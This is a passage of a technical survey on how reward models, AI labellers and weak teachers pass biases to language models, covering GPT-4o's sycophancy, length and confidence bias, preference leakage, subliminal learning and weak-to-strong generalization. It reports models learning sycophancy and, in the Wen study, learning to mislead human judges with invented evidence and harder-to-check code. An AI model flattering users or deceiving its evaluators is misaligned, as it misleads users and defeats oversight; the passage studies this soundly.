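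OpenAI's account of the cause is more tentative. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward and updates to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but may have produced sycophancy together. The company believed that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first, shorter statement, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI reports no result for the same update without the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

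The suspected mechanism is plausible because adding a new reward can make the total favour agreement over correction, even if the old reward doesn't change. Suppose the main signal scores correction 0.3 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the total favours correction by 0.14. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it favours agreement by 0.02.

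Memory could also have contributed without affecting training. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models.

The trial before release had the same weakness as the new reward. Both relied on users' immediate reactions, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in the trial.

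### Length, confidence and style

Older reward models tend to favour long answers, and developers have worked to remove this bias. Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems to test whether they had succeeded. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 180 words, a right answer of similar length and a right answer padded to almost 480 words. A reward model without length bias would score the right answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not it was padded.

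All five reward models failed this test, though in different directions. The oldest usually chose the right answer when it was long but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer ones were less likely to choose the right answer when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

The remaining bias had little effect on which answers were selected. In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.08 in magnitude. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction that encoded length from the reward models' activations, the correlation fell to 0.01, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers did not train a policy, which could have exploited the bias by writing answers of unusual length.

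Confidence had a larger effect on the scores. When a right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a blunt wrong answer higher than a hedged one. Training with such a reward model can teach a policy to stop expressing doubt, as can training with a checker that gives no credit for "I don't know".

Two further biases had received less attention. The order in which a response listed the options affected the scores of all five reward models. The scores also depended on how closely the response's wording matched the typical wording of particular language models. This effect was weak on average, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

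Wang and colleagues studied how length bias in a reward model affects the policy trained with it. They trained reward models with different amounts of correction for length, and those with more correction ranked shorter answers higher. In comparisons with the starting policy, policies trained with the corrected reward models did better than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple length penalty. This shows that correcting the reward model helps the policy, but not how much of the original bias the policy would have acquired without the correction.

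Their results on discrimination are easier to interpret. They trained policies with ordinary and corrected reward models, using pairs from hh-rlhf that mention demographic groups. They then measured how much age, race and gender influenced the policies' decisions, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. The starting policy's average score was 0.171, where lower is better. Training with the ordinary reward model reduced it to 0.121, and training with the best corrected one reduced it to 0.058. The ordinary reward model therefore made the policy less biased, but the best corrected one would have removed about half of the bias that remained.

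### Wrong answers that convince people

A reward model with human weaknesses might also teach a policy to exploit those weaknesses in people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, Llama-2-7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO separately against two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs.

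They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more when they were right. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate before and after | Wrong answers approved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
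| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, so most of the added approval was undeserved. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

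The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The first task had only two possible answers, so the model must have defended the same wrong answer both times and changed only its argument. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models selected or invented evidence and built consistent arguments on false claims or subtle errors of reasoning. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

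The first task shows the whole chain in one experiment. The policy never interacted with the people it later misled, but the arguments it learned to convince a reward model also convinced them. For the programs, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Still, the programming result comes from training on an imitation of hurried checking, not on human ratings.

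Time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, and both models were small by current standards. The experiment also had no run with a correct reward, so it can't show how much the flawed rewards reduced accuracy.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the behaviour with a method based on a model's internal activations. The method had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

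### Sycophancy before preference training

Human raters may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models. They tested separately whether the model gives up a correct answer under pressure, adopts the user's opinions, and flatters the user when giving advice. After imitation training alone, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

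The test of opinions produced the largest later increases. It measures how often the model sides with the user:

| Model | After pre-training | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Preference training mattered for Tülu 3 but not for SmolLM3. In OLMo 3, most of the increase came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If agreement did not affect those rewards, this would be an example of drift.

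These results are good evidence against the idea that preference training creates sycophancy in a neutral model, but they don't show that the training's blind spots are harmless. A supervisor that penalized undeserved agreement might have lowered these figures, and Yang and colleagues had no such run for comparison. By their measure of sycophancy in the models' internal activations, the preferred answers in the training data were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones for all three models, so the data favored agreement even where this had little visible effect.

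The preference stages they studied used Direct Preference Optimization or a related method, so the results provide little evidence about bias that grows while a policy trains against a separate reward model.

The raters' influence may also have begun earlier. Leading AI models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote many of the examples that the three models imitated. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the leading models' developers have not published their training recipes.

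## What a model takes over from an AI labeller

An AI model can replace the human raters. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimate that its labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. This removes the raters' habits from the training signal, but an AI labeller has its own blind spots and may share some of them with the model it trains.

### Labels for a reward model, or scores during training

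In the original form of RLAIF, the labeller reads a prompt and two answers and chooses the better one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had the labeller write out its reasoning and then measured how likely it was to continue with "1" or "2". They kept both probabilities, such as 60% and 40%, as the label. A separate reward model learned from these labels and scored the policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

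The reward model learns from answers written before training begins. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those examples, so the reward model's scores can become less reliable. Direct scoring avoids this problem because the labeller grades every new answer. Lee and colleagues asked the labeller for a grade from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible grades, weighting each by the probability the labeller gave it. If the labeller gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the answer gets 7.5.

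A labeller can also compare the policy's answers with each other. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes one version in which each of *n* answers takes part in 2(*n* − 1) comparisons and receives its average score as its reward. A group of eight answers needs 56 comparisons. Another version needs fewer comparisons because it compares every answer with a single one from the group.

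### AI feedback against human feedback

Lee and colleagues worked with Google's PaLM 2 models. The largest one labelled pairs of answers, and the smallest served as the policy. For each of three tasks, they trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels for the same dataset. People then compared the results without relying on either reward model. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy named:

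| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from the smallest model against starting policy | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scoring by the smallest model against starting policy | 74% | 66% |

The third task was harmless dialogue, where people rated each answer separately. They judged 64% of the starting policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% after human feedback and 88% after AI feedback. The test measured only harmlessness, so a policy could score well by refusing more often.

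Training with AI feedback and training with human feedback both made summaries longer, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. After an adjustment for length, the trained models' summaries beat the starting policy's 59% of the time with AI feedback and 61% with human feedback. The adjustment makes both gains smaller, but the two methods are still close.

Two policies can win equally often and still have different flaws. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details when the policy trained on AI labels did not. The AI-trained policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that was not in the original post. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

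### A labeller no larger than the policy

Smaller labellers agreed with people less often and were more easily swayed by the order of the answers:

| Labeller | Agreement with human preferences | Chose the same position after the answers swapped places | Usual choice in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | first answer |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | second answer |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | second answer |

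Guessing would give 50% agreement, and human raters agree with each other on roughly 73% to 77% of such pairs, so the smallest labeller was about midway between the two. Yet the policy trained on its labels beat the starting policy in 68% of comparisons, against 71% for the one trained on the largest model's labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and both figures were 59% when adjusted for length.

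One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues removed much of the position bias before training. They showed the labeller each pair in both orders and averaged the two results. Suppose that a labeller would prefer answer A to answer B with a probability of 70% if order had no effect, and that being second adds 2 to the logarithm of an answer's odds. The labeller then prefers A with these probabilities:

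| | A first | A second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 24% | 95% | 59% |
| A and B are equally good | 12% | 88% | 50% |

The average no longer favours either position, and A still wins when it is better, but the preference for A has weakened from 70% to 59%. Under the usual model of preferences, a reward model that fits these labels learns a score gap of 0.37 instead of 0.85. The remaining position bias acts like weaker optimization pressure, as random errors do.

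Averaging over both orders works here because swapping the answers reverses the error and changes nothing else. It can't remove a preference for long answers, because swapping the answers doesn't change which one is longer.

Lee and colleagues measured position bias only in the labels. They did not train a policy on labels collected with the answers in a single order, so we don't know how much harm the bias would have done. If the order were random, much of the bias might have cancelled out. The bias would be more dangerous if, say, the second answer always came from a more verbose model, because the reward model could then learn to reward verbosity.

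The same limit applies to their other results. They measured how well the labels agreed with people, and measured the policies on overall preference and harmlessness. They warn that a labeller's biases could pass to a policy and grow there, but they did not trace any particular bias from labeller to policy. Measurements taken before a policy is trained also don't always predict how good it will be. When they replaced their detailed prompt for the labeller with a simpler one, the reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from 74.2% to 77.9%, but the resulting policy was worse.

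In the test of direct scoring on helpful dialogue, the labeller was the same model as the starting policy, and people still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by grading itself, at least for a while. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a case where the improvement did not last. The policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge had extra training and reasoned before scoring. The policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501.

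### Written principles and evasive answers

An AI labeller's judgments also depend on what its developers ask it to look for. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLAIF at Anthropic, using a labeller that was given a set of written principles. The labeller provided the labels for harmlessness, while humans still provided those for helpfulness.

The training had two stages. In the first, a model used the principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, then learned to imitate the revised versions. In the second, an AI labeller compared pairs of answers, each time following one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. A reward model learned from these labels and the human ones.

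Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels alone, often dodged sensitive questions because raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The new model, trained partly on AI labels, more often responded to the request and explained why it objected. People also rated it as more harmless. Some of this advantage may come from the test, because Bai and colleagues had told these raters to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones.

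With too much training on the new labels, the policy became preachy and harsh, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers, and found that using many principles made the reward model more robust.

They also had to make the labels less extreme. When the labeller reasoned before choosing, it was usually almost certain of its choice, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better. The limit reduces the score gap implied by a 99% label from about 4.6 to 0.41, which greatly weakens the push towards whatever the labeller favours.

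These effects appear in the trained policies, not just in the labels. But the experiment changed the written standard and the source of the labels at the same time. Lee and colleagues point out that the experiment did not directly compare human with AI feedback. Human raters who followed the same principles might also have produced a less evasive assistant.

### A taste for its own style

AI judges often give higher scores to their own text or to text from models in the same family. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias for several judges. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. Such estimates are hard to interpret because the favoured answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters*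 (2026) cites earlier work that used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from bias.

A model can pick up the style a judge favours by training on answers from models related to the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students. For each pair of students, they calculated the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If a judge gives its own student a win rate of 62% and the other judge gives that student 38%, the average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than that.

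| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large effect involves Gemini, so the bias is stronger between some model families than others. The students did learn something that a related judge rewards, but from the judge's text rather than its labels.

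It is less clear whether a policy would learn the same style from a judge's scores. If all the answers in a GRPO group get the same bonus, it cancels out, so only differences in style between answers to the same prompt affect training. A self-preferring judge could then favour the policy's phrasings that are most familiar to the judge and make the policy's answers more uniform. The bias can affect training more when different models write the answers in each training pair, because the labeller can then favour answers from models related to it.

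The reward models Fein and colleagues tested were also, on average, only weakly sensitive to how closely an answer resembled particular language models' writing. But the researchers didn't train a policy, and the answers came from many models and prompts, so the result doesn't show how large the differences are within a group of answers from one policy.

### Values inherited from a base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on raters' preferences. If some of the original model's leanings remain after that training, the reward model can favour values that the raters never expressed.

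In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such leanings in ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference, even before any training to follow instructions.

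To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. About 100,000 pairs removed most of it, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group, trained with a method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

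This kind of blind spot can therefore shrink as labels accumulate. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is unknown how much of the blind spot would reach one. The reweighting formula implies that a policy would shift towards "freedom" wherever a Llama-based reward model scored that answer higher than the alternatives. But most of the tests used one-word answers to unusual questions, and a small difference in those scores may have little effect on a page of medical advice. A policy based on Llama would also already lean towards these values, so training it with a Llama-based reward model would change it little.

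### Traits that travel through meaningless text

In all the cases so far, a person could in principle see the labeller's preference in the answers it favours. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a stranger effect, called subliminal learning. They made a model prefer a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists began to prefer the same animal, although the lists never mentioned it.

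In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels alone could have this effect. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model was the judge. The researchers calculated how much more probable each list was under the judge when the judge's instructions said that it loved an animal, such as cats, than when the instructions were neutral. They labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, and trained the student on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. They also trained a student with the labels reversed and, as a control, another with labels from a judge whose instructions mentioned no animal.

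The table shows the share of test questions on which each trained student was more likely than the control to choose the target animal:

| Target animal | Normal labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

The labels clearly carried the trait for cats and lions, but hardly at all for pandas. This shows that labels can carry a trait, but the labelling method was unusual. Subtracting the neutral probability removes almost everything except the effect of the animal, and choosing the two most extreme lists out of five strengthens that effect.

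When the judge instead chose between two lists in the ordinary way, the effect was unreliable. One comparison used the same judge and instructions, with some students trained on normal labels and others on reversed labels. The students trained on normal labels were more likely to choose the target animal on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Successful transfer would have produced figures well above 50%. A judge whose preference came from training did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

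Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect with GRPO. The student models had about 1 to 2 billion parameters and wrote invented words or decimal numbers. Each text's score was the log-probability the judge assigned to it, with nothing subtracted. For each comparison, Kim and Choi trained two students from the same starting point, using judges with different preferences, such as one for elephants and one for tigers.

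To explain how meaningless text can carry a preference, let *B* be the logarithm of how many times likelier the student is to name elephants than tigers. For a small training step,

change in *B* ≈ η × Σ *A*(*c*)*k*(*c*),

where η is the learning rate, *A*(*c*) is the advantage of text *c*, and *k*(*c*) measures how much *B* rises when training makes *c* more likely. All the student's outputs depend on the same parameters, so *k* can be positive even for a list of invented words. If the judge that prefers elephants happens to give higher scores to texts with a positive *k*, the student moves towards elephants. This is the extreme case of a lesson from one prompt changing the answers to another.

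Kim and Choi found a reliable shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. Six of the 17 involved only numbers. When they trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores, the students moved just as far from their starting point but no longer towards different animals, so the differences between the judges' scores had caused the shift towards each judge's animal.

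The shifts were small. In the largest, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the two students by a factor of about 1.2. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve combinations, and choices changed in only two of them, which could be chance.

The judge also did not always pass on a preference. In six combinations, the researchers changed the judge's instructions from saying it loved an animal to saying it hated the animal or had merely read about it. The model shifted towards the animal in five of the six combinations with love, three with hate and two with the neutral mention. Judges that scored invented words favoured letters from their animal's name, so simply mentioning the animal explains part of the effect.

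Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness. By the end of training, students had moved towards the judge's trait in four of twelve combinations and away from it in two. The choices implied by the students' probabilities changed by at most about one percentage point. Students can therefore acquire undesirable traits this way, but these experiments show no large effect. The experiments also used log-probabilities as scores, whereas most AI judges give a grade or verdict, which may carry much less of the hidden signal.

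### Shared origins and shared mistakes

The hidden traits transferred best between copies of the same model. When Kim and Choi used a judge from another family, or one with 8 billion parameters from either family, they detected no transfer. These judges also scored texts differently depending on their preferred animal, but they favoured different texts, and making the student more likely to produce those texts did not increase its preference for the animal. A labeller with a different origin therefore seems to offer some protection against this kind of transfer.

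A judge can also reinforce a model's ordinary factual errors if it shares them. Suppose the medical assistant and its judge started from the same model, which had learned the wrong dose for one medicine in ten. When asked about those medicines, the assistant tends to write the wrong dose and the judge tends to accept it, so training reinforces the mistake. An unrelated judge might also be wrong about one medicine in ten, but mostly about different ones. Where it expects a wrong dose that the assistant never writes, it rejects every answer, and the assistant learns nothing from those questions. The two judges are equally accurate, but the related one reinforces more of the assistant's errors.

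Zhu and Kang imitated a judge that shares the policy's mistakes by training the policy with wrong answer keys that listed those mistakes. This left the policy less accurate than training with correct keys did. Lee and colleagues saw gains with a model that graded itself, but the two results are compatible because a model can be good at recognizing its better answers and still accept the errors it makes every time. Lee and colleagues' human raters gave only an overall preference, which doesn't show whether such errors remained.

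A model can also benefit from sharing an origin with the reward model that trains it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained policies from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with 17 reward models. Most reasonably accurate reward models built from the same line of models raised the policy's average on nine tests from 54.1 to around 60. Reward models with a different starting point often failed to help, even when they ranked prepared answers very well. Some of these came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same pre-trained base as Tülu 3, so a shared base was not always enough. The tests measured general ability and could not show whether the policies that improved had also inherited their reward models' blind spots.

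A related judge also doesn't seem especially easy to fool. Wang trained a small Qwen policy on school mathematics, using judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The Qwen judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose 37% of the way from its initial level to 100%, compared with 67% for a Llama judge and 85% for an OLMo judge. But the Qwen judge was also the most accurate of the three at the start, so the comparison can't separate the effect of family from the effect of accuracy.

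A labeller from another developer may be less independent than it appears. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This also limits what developers can gain by combining several judges, since voting can't correct a mistake that all of them make.

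## When a weaker model labels data for a stronger one

As models improve, developers may no longer have supervisors more capable than the models they train. In the simplest version of this problem, a weaker teacher labels examples and a stronger student learns to imitate the labels. The student learns to repeat a teacher's error if it can predict when the teacher will make it. The error doesn't have to earn a higher score, as an exploitable error does in reinforcement learning, because no judge scores the student's answers.

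Suppose a teacher marks proposed doses as safe or unsafe and is right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are random, the student can't predict them, so it fits the labels best by giving the right verdict a probability of 80% on every question. If it then picks the more likely verdict each time, it is always right. But suppose the teacher is wrong about every dose in micrograms, and these make up 20% of the questions. The student can fit these labels perfectly by copying the mistake, and it ends up 80% right, like its teacher.

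### The founding experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models to stand in for human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on correct labels, then had it label new examples. They fine-tuned a larger model on these labels and a second copy of the larger model on correct labels. The second copy's performance, which they call the ceiling, shows how well the first could have done. The largest model in the study used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest.

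Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

One of their smaller experiments gives numbers for a worked example. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled 40,000 photographs for two newer models whose pre-training had used no labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of test images. The stronger student reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%, so

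PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%.

The weaker student reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. The harm from the teacher's errors, measured as the distance to the ceiling, was 10.7 points for the stronger student and 3.0 for the weaker one, although the stronger student also gained more over its teacher.

### Language tasks, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and the human preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. The language tasks covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and each required a yes-or-no answer. The student beat its teacher in almost every case, but the margin varied widely.

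On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. This share rose with the size of both teacher and student. In chess, where the model had to find the best move, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, larger chess students recovered less of the gap. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labelled its data, helped in chess but made little difference on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

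Reward models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues don't settle why, but the share recovered rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This suggests that, without this step, the student represented only weakly what makes an answer good, so the teacher's labels had little existing knowledge to bring out.

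The labels treated as correct for reward modelling were human preferences, including any bias the raters had toward agreement or confidence. A student with a PGR of 1 would have learned any such bias in full. Burns and colleagues also didn't use their reward models to train a policy, which might have found and exploited errors that hardly affect accuracy on a fixed test.

### Signs of copying

To see whether students copied their teachers' mistakes, Burns and colleagues measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer. If a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a student that is always right agrees with it 70% of the time. A student can agree more often than that only by repeating some of the teacher's mistakes. In the experiments, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the teacher's accuracy.

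Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Developers can't do this in practice, because finding the peak requires correct labels.

Larger students agreed with the teacher less than smaller students did, especially on questions the teacher got wrong, even though they had more capacity to learn its mistakes. Pre-trained models seem to be hard to train to reproduce a smaller model's particular mistakes, at least with a limited number of examples.

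### Errors the student can reproduce

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues controlled how easily the student could reproduce its teacher's mistakes. They trained simple linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal representation of science questions, a long list of numbers called features. The teacher could use only the first *k* features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any teacher exactly by ignoring the rest. They trained the teachers on 10,000 questions and had them label another 13,000 for the student.

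They compared three kinds of error:

| Errors in the labels | How the researchers made them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | labels from a teacher that uses some of the student's features | student little better than the teacher |
| Random | correct labels, flipped at random until their accuracy matched the teacher's | student much more accurate than the labels |
| Mixture | labels from a teacher with 300 features, with random flips added | student about as accurate as that teacher without the flips |

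The first two sets of labels were equally accurate, so the difference in results must come from the pattern of the errors. When the errors were reproducible, the student agreed with the teacher far more often than the teacher was right. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the student had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights. In the mixture, the random errors averaged out, but the student still learned the teacher's own errors.

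Burns and colleagues found the same dependence when they fine-tuned whole models on the language tasks. They created several sets of labels with the same error rate, for instance by flipping the labels of random questions or of the longest ones. When the longest questions had flipped labels, students quickly learned to get those questions wrong. When the flips were random, students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

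In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to every question and asking for the student's opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The student's knowledge about the questions had not changed, but repeating the verdict had become the easiest way to fit the labels.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues reduced copying with a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own verdicts. For a yes-or-no question, the student learns towards

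target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's verdict,

where the teacher's label is a probability and the student's verdict is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the teacher gives "safe" a probability of 0.8, while the student gives it 0.1, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. Plain imitation would have pulled the student up to 0.8, but with this target it can keep its answer of "unsafe" and, if that answer is right, avoid the teacher's mistake.

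The same arithmetic can entrench a mistake. If the dose is safe and the teacher is certain of it, the target is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, so the student still learns to answer "unsafe". Once α exceeds 0.5, no label can outweigh the student's answer to a question, and only what the student learns from other questions can change it. The teacher has a chance to correct the student early on, while α is still rising, but training then reinforces any misconception that remains.

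With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer mistakes. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain imitation, perhaps partly because they know less and it entrenches their mistakes. It also lowered accuracy on some datasets. The method assumes that the developer knows roughly how common each answer is, which is practical only when there are few possible answers. When the question contained the teacher's verdict, the confidence loss raised the average PGR to only 4.6%, with large differences between tasks.

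An alternative is to discard doubtful labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the teacher was right about 60% of the time, but not when it was right 70% to 80% of the time. *Trust Functions* (2026) applies the same idea by learning when to trust the teacher, and notes that students in earlier work still performed worse than models trained on correct labels.

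### The gain as disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain why a student can beat its teacher without seeing a correct label. Their basic theorem covers predictions of numbers and measures error as the average squared difference. It has three assumptions:

- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two of them is also in the set. This holds if fine-tuning changes only the model's last layer.
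- The true function is in the set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's labels.

Imagine each function as a point. The student starts from the teacher's point and moves to the nearest point of its own set. At that point, the direction back to the teacher and the direction to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, the student could get closer to the teacher by moving towards the truth. The theorem of Pythagoras, extended to such angles, then gives

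student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement,

where disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. The student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which it fails to imitate it.

Suppose a student can learn only rules of the form "so many milligrams per kilogram". The right rule is 5, and the teacher labels three cases:

| Child's weight | Right dose | Teacher's label | Student after training |
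|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 50 mg | 70 mg | 60 mg |
| 20 kg | 100 mg | 100 mg | 120 mg |
| 30 kg | 150 mg | 190 mg | 180 mg |

The rule closest to these labels is 6 milligrams per kilogram. The teacher's average squared error is 667 and the student's is 467. The average squared disagreement between them is 200, exactly the difference between their errors. The teacher's labels combine a rate that is too high with a scatter of +10, −20 and +10 milligrams around it. The student can represent the rate but not the scatter, so it learns the full error in the rate and drops the scatter. As a result, it gets the 20-kilogram child's dose wrong, although the teacher had it right.

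When the student cannot represent the true function, its disagreement with the teacher is a less reliable sign of improvement. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with two cases in which the labels have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would arise if the teacher's error had two independent parts of 4 and 1, and the student's limitations added an error of 2. A student that can represent only the smaller part would have an error of 1 + 2 = 3, while one that can represent only the larger part would have an error of 4 + 2 = 6, which is higher than its teacher's 5.

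A developer can't always tell these cases apart by looking at the labels and the trained student. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the labels and the trained student are the same but the correct answers differ. In one, the student's error is 3 lower than the teacher's, and in the other it is 1 higher. They propose collecting some correct labels, and the number needed depends on how much the existing labels leave undecided. Their theory covers linear students, and they tested it only on synthetic data.

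Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a similar result without assuming a convex set or a student that can represent the truth. Their result describes the average over many possible teachers and students, and includes an extra term that can cancel the gain. This term disappears when a student's predictions match the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. The student then keeps what those teachers have in common, including any errors they all share, and loses the quirks of its own teacher. In one linear regression example, making the student large enough is sufficient to remove the term.

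Xu and colleagues' theory also favours students that make confident predictions, which fits the success of the confidence loss.

### Where the student's advantage comes from

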